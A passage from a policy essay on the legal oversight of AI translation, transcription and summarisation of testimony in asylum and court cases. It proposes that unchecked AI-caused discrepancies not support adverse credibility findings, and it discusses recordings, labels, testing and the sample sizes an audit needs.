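These translations tell parents what a report alleges. If a translation is wrong, a parent may answer an allegation that nobody made, and the English record of that answer may look evasive. Sanchez and Howard also list translation into English as a future opportunity, which would bring the system closer to producing the record of what people say. They list the wording of the disclaimer and the retention of the translated copy as legal issues to resolve. A parent would need that copy to show what she had read.

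The shortage of interpreters has led two other states to consider very different rules. According to the American Translators Association, a rule proposed to the Ohio Supreme Court in 2025 would have let AI help with basic interpreting but banned it wherever a person's rights are at stake. The rule would also have let courts use AI to translate general information, such as opening hours, if they disclosed its use, but not to translate legal forms.

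Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 292, from May 2025, would instead let courts use AI "in lieu of or in addition to an interpreter" in civil and criminal cases. Slator's *Proposed Wisconsin Bill Could See Courts Introduce AI Interpreting and Translation* (2025) notes that the state has 135 certified court interpreters for more than 167,000 residents with limited English. The bill leaves the decision to each court and contains no detailed guidelines. Both were still proposals when these accounts appeared in mid-2025.

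The Indian state of Kerala went further than Wisconsin proposed, though for transcription rather than interpreting. Its High Court told trial courts to record witness testimony with a speech recognition tool, Adalat.AI, from 1 November 2025. Judges or their staff had often written or typed this testimony. The High Court's AI policy also requires a translator or judge to verify AI translations, and requires courts to keep a record of when they use AI and how people checked its output. This record could help an appeal court trace an error to the software, but the court would still need the original audio to establish what the witness said.

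### Britain's asylum tools

Britain has no general AI law. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, sets standards for departments that use AI, including openness, meaningful human control and assurance (testing and monitoring whether a system can be trusted). General laws on human rights, equality, data protection and fair decision-making also apply.

In March 2026, a month before the Home Office gave its summariser to all asylum caseworkers, lawyers assessed the tool against these standards. Their joint opinion, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), also covers the tool that searches country policy. It concludes that claimants have a right to know that the Home Office uses AI in their cases, to know how it does so, and to receive the summaries. The lawyers think the Home Office is likely to be acting unlawfully by not telling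 claimants.

The lawyers argue that fairness requires that a person can respond to the material used against her, and she can't correct a summary she has never seen. This argument doesn't depend on proof that a summary caused a wrong refusal. The opinion adds that relying on a faulty summary could lead a caseworker to overlook relevant evidence or base a decision on a factual mistake, both established grounds for challenging a decision in court. The Home Office also has a legal duty to make adequate enquiries, which the lawyers think includes testing the tools for accuracy, bias and effects on decisions.

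Data protection law may give claimants a more practical remedy. According to the opinion, the Home Office breaches this law if a summary of someone's personal data is inaccurate, or if it denies the person access to the summary to correct errors. A lawyer could therefore request the summary as personal data without first proving that it affected the decision.

Open Rights Group, which commissioned the opinion, campaigns against these tools, and no court has adopted the opinion's conclusions. The lawyers also had to work from public information, and they found no clear guidance there telling caseworkers to consider all the original material.

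When an MP asked in April what process exists to correct errors, Norris referred to existing quality controls and feedback mechanisms but mentioned no way for a claimant to correct a summary. He also said that the Home Office did not use AI to transcribe asylum interviews. In an earlier answer on testing, he said that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had reviewed and agreed the methods used in the pilots. That is some reassurance about the pilots' design, but it doesn't address a claimant's right to see the output.

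The Home Office has confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles, according to Alsherif and Deen. It explained this by pointing to the pilots, which began before the Playbook existed. This is a fair defence of the pilots but not of the later rollouts, since both tools came into general use after February 2025.

Open Rights Group reports that, as of October 2026, the tools were still missing from the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office had released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments and had no plans for an independent audit. Registration would not give a claimant access to her own summary, but her lawyer could learn from the register that there was one to request.

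### The missing rule on discrepancies

Most of these rules regulate how an agency uses AI, not what a judge may conclude from the result. Suppose an agency tests its translation program, discloses it and trains its staff, but the program still turns "I didn't see my brother" into "I saw my brother". None of the AI rules would stop a judge from treating the conflict with the speaker's later testimony as a sign of lying. The closest protection is the EU's rule that the recording prevails, which helps if someone listens to the original speech. *IS* helps some criminal defendants when nobody can check the interpreting.

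In the table, "no" means that the rule has no specific duty on that point.

| Rule or guidance | Disclosure | Testing | Human review | Retention | Correction by the speaker | Limits on using a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Logs | No | No |
| AI Act, exempt translation and summaries | Possibly, for live apps | No | No | No | No | No |
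| EU asylum procedure rules | No | No | No | Interview audio | Comments on the record | Recording prevails if in doubt |
| Directive 2010/64 and *IS* | No | Steps to ensure quality | Courts can review quality | Note that interpreting took place | Complaint about quality | Indirect, in some criminal cases |
| US rules on high-impact AI | Public inventory | Yes | Staff training and fail-safes | No | Appeal process | No |
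| California SB 524 | Notice in the report | No | Officer signs | First draft and usage record | No | No |
| Utah police report law | Notice in the report | No | Officer certifies | No | No | No |
| NCSC advice | Disclaimers | Audits | Certified translators | No | Error reports | No |
| UK *AI Playbook* | General duty of openness | Yes | Meaningful human control | No | General principle of redress | No |

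## What oversight should AI-mediated testimony have?

A tribunal could fill this gap with a two-sentence rule:

Decision-makers must not base an adverse credibility finding on a discrepancy in testimony that AI has translated, transcribed or summarized until a qualified person has checked the discrepancy against the original speech. If nobody kept a recording of the speech, decision-makers must disregard the discrepancy.

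No court or legislature appears to have adopted such a rule. The *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, come closest. When courts record interpreted hearings, CEPEJ advises them to capture both the original speech and the interpretation. It also wants courts that use AI to have ways to verify or correct the output. But it doesn't say what judges should do with a discrepancy that nobody has verified.

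### How a tribunal would apply the rule

The rule applies if an AI system transcribed, translated or summarised either version of the account. The original is normally an audio recording, but it is a video for sign language and the text in the speaker's own language for a written statement. A qualified person is someone with proven skill in the speaker's language and dialect who had no part in producing the record. Whoever wants to use the discrepancy, usually the government, should arrange and pay for the check.

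If the check confirms that the speaker gave two different accounts, the judge can weigh the difference as usual, after hearing her explanation. If the software caused the difference, the judge disregards it, and the checker looks at other important passages from the same software. If the words have two possible meanings, somebody should ask the speaker which one she meant. CEPEJ recommends this for ambiguous testimony in court, because otherwise the interpreter has to guess. If the recording is inaudible, the judge gives the discrepancy no weight.

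Giving no weight to a discrepancy that can't be checked is stricter than the statistics require. In the earlier illustration, an intermediary's frequent errors weakened a discrepancy without making it worthless. But that calculation needed an error rate, and nobody knows the rate for a particular app on a particular phone in a particular dialect, so a judge who gave the discrepancy "some" weight would be guessing. The strict rule also gives agencies a reason to keep recordings, because they can't use a discrepancy they can't check. Its drawback is that some real contradictions will go unused.

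The duty to read all the evidence, which Norris cited in Parliament, can't replace the check, because a caseworker can't tell by rereading an English transcript whether it matches what the speaker said in Dari.

A British immigration judge could probably apply the rule now when deciding how much weight to give the evidence. In the United States, the REAL ID Act lets judges rely on almost any inconsistency, so a binding version would probably have to come from the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department or Congress.

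The rule restricts only one use of an AI-produced text. A judge can still disbelieve someone for other reasons. The judge should also be just as cautious about an unchecked translation that helps the speaker. If the opposing representative in *AA*, the case Lee describes, had challenged the ChatGPT translation, the fair response would have been to compare it with the Arabic.

### A constructed case, from interview to decision

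Suppose Laila, a Dari-speaking teacher from Afghanistan, claims asylum because Taliban fighters detained her for teaching girls. At her screening interview, which nobody records, an officer uses a translation app on his phone and types on the form that the men held her for three weeks.

Laila then submits a statement in Dari with a machine translation into English. At the main interview a qualified interpreter translates, and the asylum office records both voices. Speech recognition transcribes the interpreter's English, and a language model summarises the transcript.

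The caseworker finds three discrepancies:

- The screening form has three weeks of detention, but the interview transcript has three days.
- The English statement dates the arrest to early 2020, but the transcript has early 2021.
- The statement has "we were walking home" just before the arrest, but in the transcript Laila was alone.

Without the rule, he could refuse the claim on all three. Under the rule, he sends the Dari statement and the relevant minutes of the recording to a translator who has not worked on the case. She writes down what she hears before she reads the English, so that the transcript doesn't influence her.

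The Dari statement dates the arrest to the Afghan month of Dalw 1399, which fell in early 2021, but the software had converted the year wrongly. Laila gave the same month and year at the interview, so she did not contradict herself. The translator then checks the other dates in the statement and finds a second one with the same error, which nobody had noticed.

The discrepancy over "we", by contrast, is Laila's own, because she wrote the word in Dari and then said at the interview that she was alone. When the caseworker asks her about it, she answers that a colleague had walked with her as far as the bazaar and left before the men arrived. The caseworker can accept or reject this explanation.

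No one can check the length of the detention, because the app saved nothing and the officer who used it knows only the English he saw on his screen. Laila may have told him three weeks, but the caseworker gives the difference no weight.

His decision should state all three results and attach the translator's notes. He then has to weigh one discrepancy about a minor detail along with everything else in the file. Laila could still lose, for example if he finds her explanation unconvincing and other evidence counts against her. But on appeal her lawyer won't have to discover the calendar error from the refusal letter.

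### What agencies and courts would have to do

The rule works only if somebody kept the original and knows that software was involved. Agencies can also prevent many discrepancies before a judge sees them, but this takes seven measures, each with drawbacks.

| Measure | Who must act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original audio and every draft | Agencies and courts, with software that can store them | Secure storage and staff time to disclose files |
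| Label machine-produced words | Agencies, interpreters, and anyone who files a translation | A few minutes per document |
| Link each summary sentence to its source | Developers, if agencies' contracts require it | Software development |
| Let the speaker correct the text | The agency that interviews her | Interpreter time, sometimes a second meeting |
| Test by language and dialect before use | Agencies, preferably with a shared national testing body | Recordings and bilingual testers |
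| Audit live output independently | An inspectorate or outside researchers with access to files | About 50 hours of checking per language |
| Keep a qualified interpreter for contested testimony | Agencies and courts, with money from legislatures | Fees and some waiting |

### Recordings and labels

Nobody can trace an error if the agency has deleted the records. *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from Language Access Advocates to the state's judicial council, reports that at least 32 county courts had used machine translation at counters and self-help centres. The advocates obtained stored transcripts through public records requests and compared the program's English with qualified translators' versions.

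One Spanish speaker apparently asked for the final document in a drunk-driving (DUI) case. The program transcribed the abbreviation as "DIU", Spanish for a contraceptive device, and translated it as "IUD". After more confusion, the clerk replied that the court had no cases for this person. The misunderstanding was clear from the transcript, but only audio could show whether the speaker or the software had swapped the letters.

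An agency should keep the audio, the first transcript and translation, every summary with its prompt, any notes an officer added, and any later edits. A recording of someone describing a rape or naming relatives could do serious harm if it leaked. Few people should have access to the files, and the agency should delete them once the time for appeals and reviews has passed. Some people may also say less when they know they are being recorded.

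Labels address a different failure, where nobody thinks to check for a machine error. The judge in *AA* discovered the use of ChatGPT only because of a stray sentence. Such hidden use may be common. *Uses of AI Translation in Public Services* (Vieira, 2024) surveyed more than 2,500 British professionals and found that a third had used machine translation at work. Most said their workplace training had never mentioned it.

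A human interpreter may be reading out a machine translation. The Professional Interpreter's *AI and Fraud in the Booth* (2026) relays accounts from two events where people hired as conference interpreters secretly read AI translations aloud. Colleagues noticed long delays and repeated mistakes in names and places. These accounts are second-hand and concern conferences, but a court interpreter working remotely could do the same. Interpreters should therefore declare any tool that supplies wording.

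A useful label identifies the passages that software produced, the tool and version, the date, the language setting and anyone who edited the result. An applicant who used a free app may not know the version, but she can give the app's name and the date. Courts shouldn't penalise people for honest labels, because people will then hide what they used. As the experiments with warnings suggest, a label doesn't show which word is wrong, so it can only prompt a check.

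Agencies should also publish a list of their AI tools. The British courts service, prosecution service and schools inspectorate have all registered their summarisers, according to Illingworth. The Home Office told him or other requesters that its records "are being completed retrospectively".

### Links and corrections

Links from a summary to its source make invented details easier to find. According to the Federation of American Scientists, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University generated police reports with three kinds of AI in 2025. In one assault case, the input said that the victim was not taken to a medical facility and gave no reason, but the AI-written report said that the victim had refused to go. A defence lawyer could use that invented refusal to suggest that the injuries were minor. An officer who followed a link to the source would see that nobody had mentioned a refusal.

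Links from a summary to the transcript don't show what the summary omits, but the same software could list the transcript passages that no summary sentence cites. A caseworker could skim that list for explanations and expressions of doubt. This would use up some of the time the summary saved, and it wouldn't catch a sentence that cites the right passage but misstates it.

The speaker should receive the transcript, any translation and any summary, and hear them read back in her language before anyone decides whether to believe her. A different interpreter or model should do the read-back, because the one that made a mistake may reverse it when translating back, and she would not hear the error. Her correction should go into the file beside the original wording, even if the official disagrees with it. If she makes the correction before anyone has pointed out a contradiction, nobody should treat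 it as an excuse.

Speakers will also need to make corrections later, once they have a lawyer or have slept. Spulak (2025), in *Machine Translation*, a guide for American state courts, recommends a complaints procedure that explains who decides, what evidence they consider and how the court will get a transcript of a live translation. A person who complains should keep any right to appeal. Speakers will still miss some errors, so the lack of a correction should not count as proof that the record is right.

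### Testing before use

A tool that works well in Spanish can fail in Armenian. Spulak cites a 2021 study of hospital discharge instructions, in which 94% of Google's translations into Spanish were accurate, compared with 82% into Chinese, 68% into Farsi and 55% into Armenian. The software has changed since then, but the 2026 tests of other texts still show large differences between languages.

Before using a system, an agency should test it on recorded interviews in each language and dialect it plans to cover, and have bilingual people count the material errors. The recordings should include accents, crying and background noise. The agency should repeat the test when the developer changes the model. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found that error rates varied between products and between types of police report, so a system's error rate on traffic accidents may be a poor guide to its error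 rate on assaults.

Small agencies can't test AI systems on their own. The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and about three quarters have fewer than 25 officers. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, develop the tests and share the results. A shared body could also pay for recordings in languages that no single agency handles often. It would have to protect the people in those recordings and keep the test material away from developers, who could otherwise train their systems on it.

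### How many samples does an audit need?

A test before purchase can't show how a system performs a year later, so somebody independent has to audit its live output. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to commission such an audit, invite an inspection and suspend its asylum tools. Illingworth reports that the Home Office justifies having no independent audit by saying the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That is a better reason to limit the rollout than to postpone the audit, because caseworkers already use the summaries in real cases.

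No audit can prove that a system never makes material errors. It can show that the error rate is probably below some limit. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random passages is:

P(no errors found) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of passages contain errors, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 passages can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of passages sampled, so an auditor would need about 3,000 error-free passages to support a limit of 0.1%.

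The passages must be a random sample of live output, preferably one from each of 300 interviews. Thirty passages from the same interview may all contain the same calendar error or all be free of it, so they provide less information than 30 from different interviews. The limit also applies only to individual passages. A whole interview contains many passages, so it is more likely to include an error.

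An audit can allow some errors, but the auditor should decide in advance how many. To support the same 1% limit, a plan that allows one error needs about 475 passages, and one that allows two needs about 630. A plan that allows none needs only about 300, but a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass it only 22% of the time.

The result also depends on how many errors the checkers catch. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out that a medical study's finding of no harm depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the checkers catch only half of the material errors, a sample of 300 with no errors found supports an upper limit of about 2%, not 1%.

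Auditors may miss errors in AI text. When Carnegie Mellon researchers asked experienced police officers to correct reports with planted errors, the officers missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI text. An auditor can measure her own team's skill by planting realistic errors, such as a lost negation, and counting how many the team finds.

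### Why one figure for all languages is misleading

Suppose an auditor checks 290 Spanish passages and 10 Tigrinya ones and finds no errors. The ten clean Tigrinya passages support a limit of only about 26% for that language, not the 1% that all 300 passages together seem to support. If the software gets one Tigrinya passage in ten wrong, there is still a 35% chance that all ten in the sample are correct.

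An average accuracy rate can hide poor translation in one language, even when the auditor finds errors. At the accuracy rates in the hospital study, a sample of 900 Spanish instructions and 100 Armenian ones would be about 90% accurate overall, although nearly half of the Armenian instructions would be wrong.

The rule of three also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. To claim a 1% limit for Tigrinya, an agency therefore needs about 300 clean Tigrinya passages, and another 300 for translation from English into Tigrinya. Dialects that differ enough to affect the software need their own samples.

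If a bilingual checker takes ten minutes per passage, 300 passages take 50 hours. Checking twenty languages would take 1,000 hours for one direction of translation. An office that interviews only 40 speakers of a language each year may never collect a large enough sample of separate interviews. Such an office should have a person check every important passage in that language, or not use the software for testimony.

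Police departments have tried simpler audits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Boulder's department compared AI-written reports with video each month, and Oklahoma City's compared them with reports written by officers. For courts, NCSC's *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) recommends a governance committee that includes people with authority, technical staff and outside experts. Such a committee could oversee testing and retention, but the people who approved a tool shouldn't be the only ones auditing it.

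### When is a human interpreter necessary?

Contested testimony is any account that someone may use to decide whether to believe the speaker. The main asylum interview always counts, and so does a police interview about a disputed event. A qualified interpreter can notice an unclear answer and ask about it while the speaker is still there. Spulak advises courts never to use machine translation in the courtroom, partly because a small mistake can make someone lose important rights.

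Interpreters make material errors too, so a recording is still needed when they are present. If no qualified interpreter is available locally, CEPEJ suggests looking abroad. Its example is a court in Vienna that appoints a Somali interpreter in Berlin to work remotely. For a very rare language, a court might have to use a bilingual member of the community. In that case, CEPEJ wants the court to check the person's independence, ask short questions at a moderate pace and record the session where the law allows.

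Lighter rules are enough when nobody can later use the output against the speaker. A machine can translate directions to a toilet, opening hours or a reminder to bring an identity document, but the person should know that a machine is translating and be able to ask for a human. A hearing date needs more care. Spulak warns that a mistranslated date could lead to an arrest or a lost case, so scheduling software should take the date directly from the court's calendar, show it in numerals and give a phone number.

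Simple conversations can become complicated. The person who mentioned a DUI was at an information service, not in a hearing, but soon needed to explain how the document related to an immigration case. Staff should stop using the app and call an interpreter when someone begins to describe their case. The SAFE AI Task Force (2025), which writes guidance on AI interpreting, has published a toolkit to help organisations decide which conversations to reserve for human interpreters.

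AI can also help the human checker. Software can highlight every name, number or "not" that two speech recognition programs transcribe differently. It can flag dates in other calendars and pronouns that the original language leaves out.

Such software should flag possible machine errors and leave any judgement about the speaker's honesty to people. The checker should also listen to some passages that the software did not flag.

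### Are there enough interpreters?

Many courts already have too few interpreters. *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026) reports that Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. The problem is worse for less common languages. According to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement data cited by the Center for American Progress, the agency provided interpreting more than half the time for only two of the ten Indigenous languages that people in its custody requested most.

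The central rule requires a checker to listen only to the disputed passages, not the whole interview, and the checker can do this from another country a week later. Interpreter shortages also depend partly on pay. *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over 'unfair labor practices'* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reports that court interpreters in Northern California complained of wages far below those of their federal counterparts. But higher pay won't immediately produce a qualified interpreter for every Mayan language. Where no checker exists, the government has to decide the case without relying on the discrepancy.

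Delay harms claimants too, especially those in detention. American immigration courts have millions of pending cases and just over 600 judges, after more than 200 left in 2025 and early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*. The rule limits this delay by requiring a check only if the decision maker wants to hold a discrepancy against someone. A caseworker who thinks the difference is trivial can ignore it and decide the same day. A full read-back takes longer, and agencies should schedule time for it.

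Letting claimants waive the check to save time would be risky, because they could be pressured into it. In a Los Angeles eviction case that Language Access Advocates describe, two judicial officers pressed a Cantonese-speaking tenant to continue without an interpreter. One told her lawyer that insisting on an interpreter would weaken her position in settlement talks, because the landlord's legal fees would grow while they waited. A detained asylum seeker would find such pressure even harder to resist.

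### Why single out machines?

Human interpreters can make equally serious errors. A Mayan woman from Guatemala said she had trouble because of her "blouses". She meant that people persecuted her for wearing a *huipil*, a traditional woven blouse that identified her as Indigenous. The interpreter didn't understand or didn't explain this, and the United States rejected her claim and deported her, according to the Center for American Progress.

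In principle, the same rule should therefore cover human interpreters. If it covered only AI, an agency could avoid it by hiring an untrained interpreter and recording nothing. Starting with AI is still reasonable because the software already needs the audio or text as input, which makes it easy to save, and because one faulty system can affect thousands of cases. Wherever a recording exists, judges should check a human interpretation in the same way.

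Sometimes AI will also be better than the help a person would otherwise get. In 2018, a US border agent repeatedly asked Mario Perez Domingo in Spanish whether he was the father of the two-year-old girl with him. Domingo spoke only Mam and couldn't understand. The agent separated them, and they were reunited weeks later, after a DNA test. Even a mediocre Mam translation app might have prevented the separation.

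In a CSA Research survey reported in undated slides from the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, 44% of respondents agreed that a machine interpreter is better than none, but only 1% thought automated interpreting already matched qualified people in complex conversations. Because these are opinions and the technology is improving quickly, agencies should rely on current tests instead.

The rule would have let the agent use an app to ask Domingo about his daughter, and would only have stopped a later judge from using the app's unchecked English to call him a liar. If tests show that a system makes fewer material errors than qualified interpreters in a particular language, agencies should reconsider requiring a human interpreter in that language. They should still keep the recording and check disputed passages, since a better system can still get an important sentence wrong.

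### Could liars blame the machine?

Some people will falsely claim that software changed their words. A recording makes this harder, because a checker can hear what the speaker said. This helps the government as much as it helps honest claimants. Without a recording, a judge may have to choose between a speaker's complaint and an official's confidence in the app.

When nobody kept the original, the rule will let some liars avoid being caught in a contradiction. Agencies can limit this by recording every interview. This problem is harder to prevent when the claimant controls the original, for example if she translates her own statement with an app and then deletes the Dari text. The judge should not use a discrepancy in the English against her, but doesn't have to accept the English as support for her claim either, so she would lose most of the benefit of the statement by deleting the original.
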